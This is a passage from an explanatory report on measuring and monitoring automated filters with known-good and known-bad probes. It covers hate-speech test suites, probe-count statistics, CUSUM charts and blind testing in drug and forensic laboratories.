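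An operator who stores only "accept" or "reject" for each probe would have to reconsider every probe when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead stores facts about each of its 265 test images, such as whether it shows nudity and whether the setting is medical, and a small program applies the current policy to those facts. The same image can then pass under a policy for medical education and fail under one for families. Of the 265 images, 262 pass under at least one policy and fail under another.

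Many filters kept deciding as before when they were given changed policies. Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, scored 1.6 out of 100 on a measure that rewards only correct changes of decision. After a policy change, the operator should therefore start with the probes whose correct answer has changed.

### Which cases to include

Any set should include some plainly good cases. If the filter rejects one, the rejection is hard to explain away and usually means something has broken badly. But a filter can accept all of them and still make many mistakes, because mistakes tend to occur near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases.

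Tuzhykov's results show how strongly they cluster there. He used five kinds of harmless message, and the service wrongly flagged these shares:

| Kind of harmless message | Cases | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message with the harmful part removed | 171 | 10 (5.8%) |
| Ordinary message on the same topic, such as a bank's real warning | 624 | 8 (1.3%) |
| Warning or educational text | 133 | 0 |
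| Account of an incident that is over | 126 | 0 |
| Unrelated everyday message | 99 | 0 |

If Tuzhykov had sent only everyday messages, the service would have looked faultless. But failures near the boundary with harmful content are harder to interpret. Seven of the ten flagged rewrites were originally in Ukrainian, and he can't tell whether the service handles such texts poorly or those rewrites still contained too much of the original harm.

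Matched pairs make failures easier to interpret. The two cases in a pair differ in one feature, so if the filter misjudges only one of them, the operator knows to examine that feature. The feature should change the decision in some pairs, as with "hate" and "love", and make no difference in others. Röttger and colleagues put the names of seven groups into the same template sentences, and one of the models they tested classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. For the technical lead's company, the useful pair would have been the same CV with and without the word "AngularJS".

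The two examples in a pair can differ in ways their author didn't intend. If the harmful examples are all longer than the harmless ones, for instance, a filter could score well just by measuring length. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), which tests filters for medical AI systems, guards against this by giving both examples in each pair the same topic and nearly the same length. In one of its collections, the unsafe texts average 123.5 characters and the safe ones 123.8.

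### Functional test suites

HateCheck arranges its cases as a *functional test suite*, a method from software engineering in which each small group of cases tests one ability. To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. The suite has 18 tests of hateful speech and 11 of harmless speech that resembles it, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed and sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

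The breakdown showed weaknesses that an average would have hidden. In a December 2020 test, Perspective, a widely used filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly accepted 98% of harmless swearing. It accepted only 4% of sentences that negate something hateful and 16% of those that quote hate speech to condemn it.

HateCheck groups its cases mostly by linguistic form, while HateModerate groups them by Facebook's rules, with at least 100 examples for each rule. A failure on a HateModerate case therefore shows which rule the filter misapplies, which is more useful to an operator with a written policy. Zheng and colleagues found difficult harmless examples for HateModerate by having a program search an existing collection for the harmless texts closest in meaning to the hateful ones. Any operator with an archive of accepted cases could do the same.

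Later suites cover more languages and media. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) added ten languages. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 picture memes, each in ten versions that differ only in the group the meme is about.

Text that condemns hate has remained a problem for moderation filters. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), three general language models tested with HateCheck wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Bhaskar and colleagues found the same weakness in every model whose errors they analysed. Tuzhykov's results are a partial exception, since the service he tested flagged none of the texts that warn about fraud or abuse. A few probes of this kind are worth sending to any moderation filter, though the filter won't necessarily flag them.

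### Why known-good cases need known-bad partners

A filter that someone has switched off passes every known-good probe.

SiftNinja, another commercial filter in Röttger and colleagues' test, came close to this. It classified 86.6% of the harmless sentences correctly, compared with between 36% and 48.5% for the other three. But it recognised only 9% of the hateful ones.

Known-bad cases are also needed to tell whether a fix lets more bad content through, because known-good cases alone can't show this. Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective at two thresholds on examples for Facebook's most serious category of hate speech. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless examples and missed 35% of the hateful ones. At 0.7, wrongful flags fell to 43%, but misses rose to 62%.

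The strictest safeguard is to count a matched pair as passed only if the filter judges both cases correctly. If each pair has one good case and one bad one, a filter that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. A filter that decides by coin toss passes a quarter of the pairs on average. The service in Tuzhykov's study passed 139 of 149 pairs.

### A 60-case set for a payment filter

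Sixty known-good payments are too few to measure a low wrongful-rejection rate in an online shop's payment filter, but they are enough to catch particular faults. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) takes this approach with 60 bad and 60 safe actions by AI agents, and compares its test set to the small tests that programmers write for single parts of a program.

The shop divides its cases into groups, or strata:

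| Stratum | Cases | How the shop knows the answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly good: repeat orders by established customers | 12 | Known outcome: several past orders, none disputed | Accept |
| Good but unusual: gifts sent to another address, orders made while travelling, large first orders confirmed by the customer's bank, rare forms of name or address (4 of each) | 16 | Construction, checked by two fraud analysts | Accept |
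| Good halves of 12 matched pairs | 12 | Construction, checked by two fraud analysts | Accept |
| Bad halves of the same pairs | 12 | Construction, checked by two fraud analysts | Reject |
| Plainly bad: company cards that the shop has put on its own list of stolen cards | 4 | Construction | Reject |
| Undecidable from the available data | 4 | The analysts agree that they can't tell | Review |

In one pair, the good case is a customer who orders from a new phone and enters the bank's confirmation code correctly. The bad case is the same except that the person enters three wrong codes and then tries a different card.

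Every hour, the shop runs all 60 cases through the model with its thresholds and rules, in a test mode that keeps the repeats out of customers' histories. Once a day it also makes a few of the purchases through the real checkout to catch broken data feeds and upstream filters. Before starting the hourly runs, it runs the set ten times. Any good order that fails in these first runs is already a finding, and the shop either corrects the filter or removes the case from the alarm count and records why.

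An alarm rule has to allow for filters that don't always give the same answer. When Tuzhykov sent identical cases to an unchanged service three times, 3.2% of them received a different decision at least once. In a set of 60 with the same instability, about two would change over three runs. The shop therefore adopts this rule:

1. If a case gets the wrong result, submit it twice more, some minutes apart. Count it as a failure only if it is wrong all three times.
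2. Raise the alarm if any plainly good or plainly bad case fails.
3. Raise the alarm if two of the four cases in any kind of unusual order fail.
4. Raise the alarm if three of the 12 pairs fail, where a pair fails if either half does.
5. Log every other failure, including those among the undecidable cases, for a weekly check.

The repeats greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each of the 16 plainly good and plainly bad cases has an independent 2% chance of a stray wrong result. Without repeats, step 2 would cause a false alarm in about 28% of runs, or six or seven times a day. With repeats, it would cause one about once a year.

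Different faults leave different patterns. With invented but plausible numbers, the set might give these results:

| Fault | Plainly good, correct of 12 | Unusual, correct of 16 | Pairs, correct of 12 | Plainly bad, correct of 4 | Step that raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 12 | 4 | None |
| Filter switched off | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 |
| New rule rejects gifts sent to another address | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
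| Someone tightened the threshold | 12 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Data feed reports every customer as new (real checkout only) | Most fail | Some fail | Not run | Not run | 2 |

A set of plainly good orders would not have revealed the tightened threshold. Its three failures among the unusual orders would not have triggered step 3 either, because each was of a different kind, so only the pairs reveal it. The broken feed, by contrast, harms the most ordinary customers, who are normally accepted because of their long history with the shop. The hourly run misses it because its probes include their own stored data.

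## How many probes are needed, and what does a clean result prove?

The shop's set of 60 cases contains 40 known-good orders, and on a normal day the filter accepts all 40. How much this result proves depends on how rare an error the shop wants to rule out.

Let *p* be the share of good cases that a fault causes the filter to reject. A good case drawn at random escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent ones all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one probe fails is therefore

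1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Good probes | Fault rejects 50% of good cases | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of catching the fault, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. That takes 59 probes if the fault rejects 5% of good cases, 299 if it rejects 1%, and 2,995 if it rejects 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figures of 299 and 2,995 for the opposite task of finding rare harmful answers from AI models.

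### The rule of three

The same equation can be solved for *p* instead of *n*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* probes all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For the shop's 40 good orders, the limit is about 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%), so a filter that wrongly rejects one good customer in twenty could still pass all 40.

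In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) warned surgeons about complication rates of zero using the rule, which he credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. He looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for that injury ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the series.

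The limit is the highest rate at which a clean run would still have had a 5% chance of happening. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Sometimes the remaining range is too wide to be useful for a decision. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies without a positive result before it came back positive for Casey, the child of one of the paper's authors. With no false positives in 13,000 tests, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anything from zero to 3 in 13,000, and the chance that Casey was ill could be anything from 100% down to 1.7%.

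They narrowed this down by adding a prior estimate. Before the screening programme, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 had seemed reasonable, so they treated that guess as one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 clean tests gave a rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill. Casey turned out to be healthy. An operator can do the same with probes. If it expects a wrongful-rejection rate of 1% and gives that guess the weight of 100 probes, then 299 clean probes lower the estimate to 1 in 399, or 0.25%. The weakness of this method is that the estimate depends on the initial guess. In Casey's case, other reasonable guesses gave rates from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000.

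Kaur instead measures the value of a clean run by how much it should shift belief between two possible error rates. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold, so the same run is strong evidence about common errors but very weak evidence about rare ones.

This arithmetic applies only to the population the probes came from. Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking test cases to real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. For example, a filter that removes every post in Welsh could still pass 3,000 probes in English.

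### From precision to a wrongful-rejection rate

An operator may know its filter's precision, which is the kind of figure Meta has published for its own removals, and want to know what rate the probes ought to find. Take a platform with a million posts a day, of which 1% break the rules. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 0.1% of the rest:

- It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 bad posts.
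- It also removes 990 of the 990,000 good ones.
- Its precision is 9,000 out of 9,990, or about 90%.

One removal in ten is a mistake, yet only one good post in a thousand disappears. To go the other way, from precision *P* to the wrongful-rejection rate *w*, one rearranges the formula for precision given earlier, where *b* is the share of bad cases and *t* the share of them that the filter catches:

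*w* = *bt*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *b*)).

The number of probes needed depends heavily on *b*, the share of posts that break the rules. If *b* were 10% instead of 1%, the same 90% precision would correspond to a wrongful-rejection rate of 1.1%, and about 270 clean probes would be enough to set that rate as an upper limit, compared with about 3,000 when *b* is 1%.

Even 3,000 probes may not be enough in practice. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, a run of that size has only a 5% chance of producing no failures, and if the true rate is half that, the chance is still less than 25%. An operator who hopes to show that the rate is below 0.1% should therefore plan for a few failures. One failure raises the 95% upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% with two failures takes about 6,300 probes.

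Expert re-review needs far fewer cases to find wrongful removals. If experts recheck 200 of the platform's removals, they should find about 20 mistakes. If the platform instead sends 200 probes resembling ordinary good posts, there is an 80% chance that all 200 would pass.

Small probe sets work better when errors are concentrated in one group, such as the customers with unusual addresses described earlier. Those customers made up 0.1% of good cases, so an operator drawing probes at random would need 2,995 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If somebody thinks to test that group, four probes from it have a 94% chance of catching the fault, even if the filter rejects only half of the group.

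### Repeats and near-copies

If a filter always gives the same answer to the same input, sending it one good payment 299 times amounts to one test. The other 298 acceptances show that the filter has not changed how it treats that payment, but they provide no new information about other payments.

A repeated probe can be very sensitive to change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour, for more than four months, to 189 online services that run language models. They analyzed the log probabilities that each model assigned to its most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than the replies themselves. These numbers vary even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore compared averages from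 two periods, then shuffled the responses between the periods many times to see how often chance produced as large a difference.

They flagged 37 suspected changes. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of further training, and an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But nobody could tell from the letter "x" whether a model had become better or worse at anything. An operator whose filter returns a score can track the scores of its fixed probes in the same way. If the scores change, the operator then has to look at the cases to find out whether the change did harm.

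Fixed probes also make it easier to compare two versions of a filter. Kaur calculates that an operator would need about 3,679 separate trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the operator sends the same probes to both versions, it can see every verdict that changed.

Some filters, especially those built on language models, give different answers to the same input, so sending a case repeatedly measures how often the filter rejects that particular case. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the model Llama 3.1 8B with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs agreed with it for 95%.

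The repeats still don't count as extra cases. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, for which the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 responses in total. It reported four prompts with a harmful response, which is a count out of 328. That count can't be converted into a rate per response because the number of harmful responses isn't given.

Near-copies fall between repeats and new cases. If an operator writes *m* probes from each template, and ρ is the correlation between the results of probes from the same template, then *n* probes are worth roughly

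*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 1 all the copies pass or fail together, and each template counts once. With ρ = 0 every probe counts in full. Kaur notes that a correlation of just 0.1 already matters: 300 probes made from 12 templates, 25 from each, are worth about 88. If they all pass, the upper limit is nearer 3.4% than 1%. (This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model of the clustering where it is substantial.)

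### Estimating a rate for all good cases

If the operator has an estimate of how common each kind of good case is, it can weight the results of a set that includes many unusual ones. The wrongful-rejection rate for all good cases is the rate in each stratum multiplied by that stratum's share of good cases (accepted and rejected alike), added up. With invented numbers for a shop:

| Stratum | Share of good orders | Probes | Rejected | Contribution to the overall rate |
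|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 90% | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 0.18% |
| New customers, ordinary orders | 9% | 300 | 6 (2%) | 0.18% |
| Unusual but good orders | 1% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 67 (6.7%) | 0.66% |

The unweighted average is ten times too high. The weighted figure depends heavily on a single failure among the regular customers. Without that failure it would be 0.48%, and with one more it would be 0.84%. To make the overall estimate steadier, the shop would have to use most of its probes on regular customers, where they find the fewest faults. It can't use the same 1,000 probes both to estimate the overall rate well and to find faults well.

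### What error seeding adds

Weinberg's estimate from planted errors has a general formula, which *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives under the name of the Mills model. If testers find *v* of *S* planted errors along with *n* real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

*N* = *Sn*/*v*.

The model also gives a confidence level for a clean result. Suppose somebody claims that a program has no errors, and testers find all 19 errors planted in it without finding a real one. If the program did contain one real error, as hard to find as the planted ones, the chance of it being the last of the 20 to be found would be 1 in 20. The confidence in the claim is therefore 95%. In general, with *S* planted errors and a claim of at most *k* real ones, the confidence is *S*/(*S* + *k* + 1).

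The first formula is the useful one for a filter. Probes alone can't measure precision, but an operator can estimate it by combining probe results with counts it already has, without releasing any suspect cases. The invented payment filter at the start of this report rejected 900 payments and accepted 8,820 that later proved good. If it accepts 98% of probes that resemble its good traffic, there were about 8,820/0.98 = 9,000 good payments. It therefore wrongly rejected about 180, so its precision is about 80%.

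If the shop's probes were a little easier than its real cases and only 1% of them failed, the estimate would fall to 89 wrongful rejections and the precision would appear to be 90%. (The estimate also fails if the filter or its vendor recognises the probes and lets them through.)

Software researchers have tested the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, with mixed results. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment in which researchers took 17 independently written programs for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Overall, planted and real errors were about equally hard to find, but individual errors varied greatly, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. Andrews (2005) found that faults generated by mechanical changes to a program resembled real faults, while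 faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. If the same is true of filters, which is only a guess, handmade probes would make the wrongful-rejection rate look too high.

The assumption is harder to check for neural networks. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), on computer vision, asks how anyone could ensure that faults injected into a network are as difficult to find as its true ones. The operator of a filter can at least partly check this by comparing the rate from its probes with the rate from a randomised release. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the probes probably don't resemble the real cases.

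### How long does it take to notice a fault?

If an operator tests at intervals of *T* and a fault begins at a random moment, the next test comes *T*/2 later on average. If each test has a chance *d* of catching the fault, it takes 1/*d* tests on average, so

expected delay = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

A weekly test that catches a fault half the time takes, on average, ten and a half days to detect it. This average holds only if each test uses fresh probes. If the probe set is fixed and the filter is deterministic, every later run will miss any fault that the first run missed.

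Testing before each change goes live removes the delay in detecting faults that the probe set can catch, but only when the operator knows about the change. Many of the services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored belonged to outside providers, which often tell customers that a named version will stay the same. An operator that rents its filter therefore also needs to test on a schedule.

A modest rise in the failure rate doesn't show up in any single test, so the operator has to accumulate evidence. The usual tool is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total that goes up with each failure and down slightly with each pass, and never drops below zero:

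*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ).

The weight *W* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the latest result would be at the raised failure rate than at the normal one. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) describes a chart designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to about 2%. Each failure adds 0.68 to the total, each pass subtracts 0.01, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches about 3.5. Six failures will trigger it if no more than about 60 passes come between them. At the normal rate of one failure in 100, the passes subtract more than the failures add, so the total keeps returning to zero.

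This chart took an average of 750 observations to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and 320 to detect a rise to 3%. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm about once every 14,400 observations. A simpler chart, which compares the failure rate in successive blocks of 200 observations, had the same rate of false alarms but needed 1,000 and 600 observations to detect the same rises.

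Rarer failures take proportionally longer to detect. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) tracked newborn babies in poor condition at a Bristol hospital, with separate charts for first-time mothers (a normal rate of 0.60%) and other mothers (0.29%). A 50% rise took 710 births to detect in the first group and 1,460 in the second. Raising the alarm limit by half would have reduced false alarms in the second group from one in 3,500 births to one in 9,390, but increased the detection time to 2,710 births. By the same scaling, if a filter normally rejects 0.1% of good cases, detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 7,500 probes.

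Average run lengths can be hard to interpret, since a few very long runs pull the average up. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, suggest setting the limit by simulation instead. This involves simulating many fault-free runs of the planned length, recording the highest total in each, and choosing the limit that only, say, 1% of those totals exceed. In their simulations of small hospitals, with seven patients a year, most charts gave no alarm even when care had got worse. A small group with few probes will have the same problem.

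### False alarms when there are many groups

If an operator tests 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The operator could divide the 5% by 20 and allow each group only a 0.25% chance, but then real faults would take longer to find.

England's healthcare regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reports that it could have run about 200,000 CUSUM charts at a time, covering some 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts. The aim was to keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms, which usually meant signalling only when a result had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising without a real change. After the regulator merged some of the smaller groups, the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first looked for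 harmless explanations, such as the way a hospital recorded its data. In the year from August 2007, they took up 42 of 85 alerts with the hospital.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a procedure has a finite average time to its first false alarm, it will eventually raise one even if nothing ever changes, and at that moment 100% of its alarms are false. The operator could keep raising the threshold over time, but a fault that begins late can then take very long to find (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026). Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the acceptable error by the expected length of monitoring. An operator that accepts an expected false share of 10% over 100 weeks would allow 0.1% per week.

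### A worked schedule

Suppose the shop's filter normally rejects 1% of fresh, ordinary good probes, and that the shop has listed 50 groups of customers whom the filter might treat badly. It could combine three tests:

| Test | Fault | Expected delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed set of 60, before every known change and every hour | A new rule rejects all gifts sent to another address | None if the shop made the change, otherwise about 40 minutes | About one a year from the plainly good and bad cases |
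| Five fresh probes from each of the 50 groups, once a week, with an alarm if two of the five fail | The filter rejects half of one group | 5 days | One every 20 weeks |
| 100 fresh probes resembling ordinary orders, spread over each day and recorded on a CUSUM chart | The overall rate rises from 1% to 2%, or to 3% | 7.5 days, or 3.2 days | One every 144 days |

The 40 minutes are an average wait of half an hour plus two repeats, five minutes apart. For the weekly test, if the filter rejects half of the group, the chance that at least two of five probes fail is 81%, so the expected delay is 7 × (1/0.81 − 1/2), or about 5 days. If the shop raised an alarm after a single failure, it would notice the fault a little sooner but have two or three false alarms every week.

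The third test takes the most work, since the shop must find 36,500 fresh orders a year. If 9,000 good orders arrive each day and the rate of wrongful rejections doubles, the filter will still wrongly reject about 675 extra orders before the alarm sounds. Sending 200 probes a day would halve that number but cause a false alarm every 72 days.

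## What have decades of blind samples in laboratories shown?

Laboratories have undergone regular blind tests for decades. From 1990 until the end of 2017, American transport employers had to send their drug-testing laboratories urine specimens under invented identities. Since 2015, a crime laboratory in Houston has slipped invented cases into its own analysts' work.

A drug-testing laboratory makes the same kind of decision as an automated filter, though it isn't fully automated. A drug-free specimen is a known-good case, and reporting drugs in it is a wrongful rejection, which toxicologists call a false positive. They call a missed drug a false negative.

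### Blind specimens in transport

The US Department of Transportation requires drug tests for workers in safety-sensitive jobs, such as airline pilots and truck drivers. At first, employers had to send three blind specimens for every 100 real ones, according to the Department's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017). In 2001 the Department cut the number to one.

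The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required blind specimens only from employers, or agents acting for several employers, with at least 2,000 covered employees, and capped the number at 50 per laboratory each quarter. About 75% of these had to be negative, 15% had to contain drugs, and 10% had to look as if a worker had tampered with or replaced the urine. In the 1990s, the negative share for large employers was about 80%.

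A blind specimen went through these steps:

1. A supplier prepared it, confirmed its contents with two kinds of chemical test, and gave it an expiry date.
2. An ordinary collection site sent it to the laboratory with the usual form and made-up initials on the bottle.
3. The collector marked it as blind only on the form's copy for the medical review officer, the doctor who checks the laboratory's results.
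4. If the result was not the expected one, whoever had submitted the specimen had to investigate.

The Department of Transportation's *What happens if the laboratory reports a result different from that expected* (2008) required employers to report a false positive to the Department, which informed the federal health department, the body that certifies the laboratories. Employers had to report a false negative only to the laboratory, so the Department collected reports of false positives but not of false negatives.

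By its account, blind specimens revealed no false positives in more than 25 years. It traced the discrepancies it learned of after 2000 to the companies that made the specimens.

### Did the clean record justify stopping?

In January 2017 the Department proposed to end the duty as an unnecessary cost. It estimated a saving of $3.15 million a year, or 50 cents per real test, by multiplying 1% of the 6.3 million annual tests by $50. The Department called this a minimum, but it did not account for the exemption for smaller employers or the quarterly maximum, so the true saving was probably lower.

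The Department's final rule (2017) summarises 25 comments on the idea. Fifteen were in favour, mainly from employers' groups and testing-industry associations, which thought the other safeguards were enough. Ten were against, including some from labour organisations and laboratory-related businesses.

| Objection | The Department's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody has shown how common false negatives are, and they endanger safety too | This is speculation without data, and any false negatives might come from badly made or expired blind specimens |
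| Laboratories take more care when any specimen could be a test | Federal oversight and commercial interest will keep them careful |
| Blind specimens make the system fairer to employees, or at least make it look fairer | No direct reply, but employees can have a second bottle of the same urine tested elsewhere |
| Laboratories are about to start testing for four more opioids | No direct reply |
| Budget cuts could weaken the health department's inspections | Congress told the Department to rely on certified laboratories, and the oversight is rigorous |

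The answer about false negatives is weak. Those reports went to the laboratories under the Department's own rules, so the Department's lack of data did not show that such errors were rare.

A clean record also can't show whether blind specimens deter carelessness, because the laboratories might have been just as careful without them. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) cite two relevant studies in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. In a 1977 study by LaMotte and colleagues, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on samples they knew to be tests. This is a good reason to make tests blind, but it doesn't show that blind tests improve ordinary work. An experiment by Cowan and Koppl (2011) comes closer to showing that. It suggests that making tests blind can cut errors by up to 46%, depending on how biased the people tested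 are and what penalties they face.

Adding four opioids to the tests was a better reason to delay ending the duty. The duty ended on 1 January 2018, the day the rule adding them took effect, and clean results for the old drugs were little evidence about the new tests. However, the laboratories were already testing for one or more of these opioids for other customers.

The record on false positives is strong, though how strong depends on the number of negative specimens. If employers sent 63,000 blind specimens a year, as the Department's estimate assumes, about 47,000 of them were negative, or about 800,000 from 2001 through 2017. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the false positive rate is then about one in 270,000 tests, or about 24 a year among 6.3 million tests. If the exemptions reduced the number of blind specimens by 90%, the limit rises to about 235 a year.

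These limits apply only to urine like the suppliers'. The negative specimens contained no drugs, whereas a real worker's urine might contain a medicine that resembles a banned drug, or a trace of a drug just below the cutoff. The known-good specimens employers sent were therefore all easy cases. The drug-positive specimens were fairly easy too, at 1.5 to 2 times the cutoff.

A false positive in a drug test is also hard to overlook, because the worker knows he has taken nothing, may lose his job, and can demand a test of the second bottle. The Department therefore had a fair case for giving up the drug-free specimens, but a poor one for giving up the rest, which tested for false negatives that no employee would report.

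Two other federal bodies have kept blind samples, although they rely on laboratories with the same certification. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), in force since February 2024, require every federal agency to send at least 3% blind samples, up to 400 a year. About 75% of the blind samples must be negative, as in the old transport rule.

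The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, is more concerned with missed drugs. Under its rule, *Blind performance testing* (eCFR, current in July 2026), only about 10% of blind samples are negative. Another 10% contain a drug at 130% to 155% of the cutoff, to provoke false negatives. In the first 90 days of a contract with a new laboratory, a plant must generally send blind samples equal to at least 20% of its specimens. After that, the minimum falls to 1% of specimens or ten samples a quarter, whichever is greater.

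According to an NRC notice about 1996 and 1997, several utilities reported problems involving blind samples and certified laboratories. The samples may have been at fault, so this doesn't contradict the transport record, but it is a reason not to assume that every programme's record was as clean.

### Houston's mock cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. Accredited crime laboratories must give their analysts proficiency tests, but the analysts usually know that they are taking one. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) describes its blind programme as an addition to those tests. A quality division, separate from the analysts, creates the mock cases. Hundl and colleagues describe the process:

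1. The division invents a suspect, using a website that generates false names, and obtains an incident number from the police records system.
2. It prepares the evidence. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the seller's label and puts the tubes in a standard police kit. For a drugs case, it can use drugs that the police were going to destroy.
3. It takes the package to the police property room, where real evidence also arrives.
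4. It requests an analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this, and warns the officer in case an analyst calls with questions.
5. An analyst receives the case, usually at random, and the division later compares the report with the expected result.

By 2018 the target was 5% of each section's monthly casework. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 samples and analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were second examinations of firearms evidence in which the examiners knew about the exercise, which leaves 861:

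| Section | Completed | Recognised | 95% upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 13% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 19% |

The limits exclude cases that were recognised as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* (Thompson and Casarez, 2020) calls the programme a breakthrough, because American courts are supposed to consider a method's error rate and most forensic disciplines don't have a reliable one. The results up to 2018 begin to provide error rates for blood and drugs, but 16 cases without an error in forensic biology are compatible with an error rate of one in six.

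Analysts recognized some tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the division's staff began writing with their other hand. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Analysts receive a gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar for a wrong guess, and the division uses their reasons for suspecting a test to improve later test cases.

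Some of the most useful findings were mistakes that the perfect score didn't reflect. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box on the officer's form that also requested fingerprint work, and the drug analysis went ahead without it. In another case, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both cases.

When a result surprised the quality division, the cause was always how it had prepared the sample. It once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. The transport programme had similar trouble with its suppliers. An operator whose probe fails should therefore check the probe as well as the filter.

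Toxicology supplies cost $28,901 in 2018, while all other supplies cost about $1,100. Staff time is a larger commitment, and Hundl and colleagues suggest a programme needs at least two full-time employees.

### Results near the cutoff

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundl and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 blind blood samples submitted up to July 2018. The laboratory correctly reported no alcohol in all 89 samples that contained none. The other 228 had one of five target concentrations. On average, their results were between 0.4% and 6.3% below target, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%.

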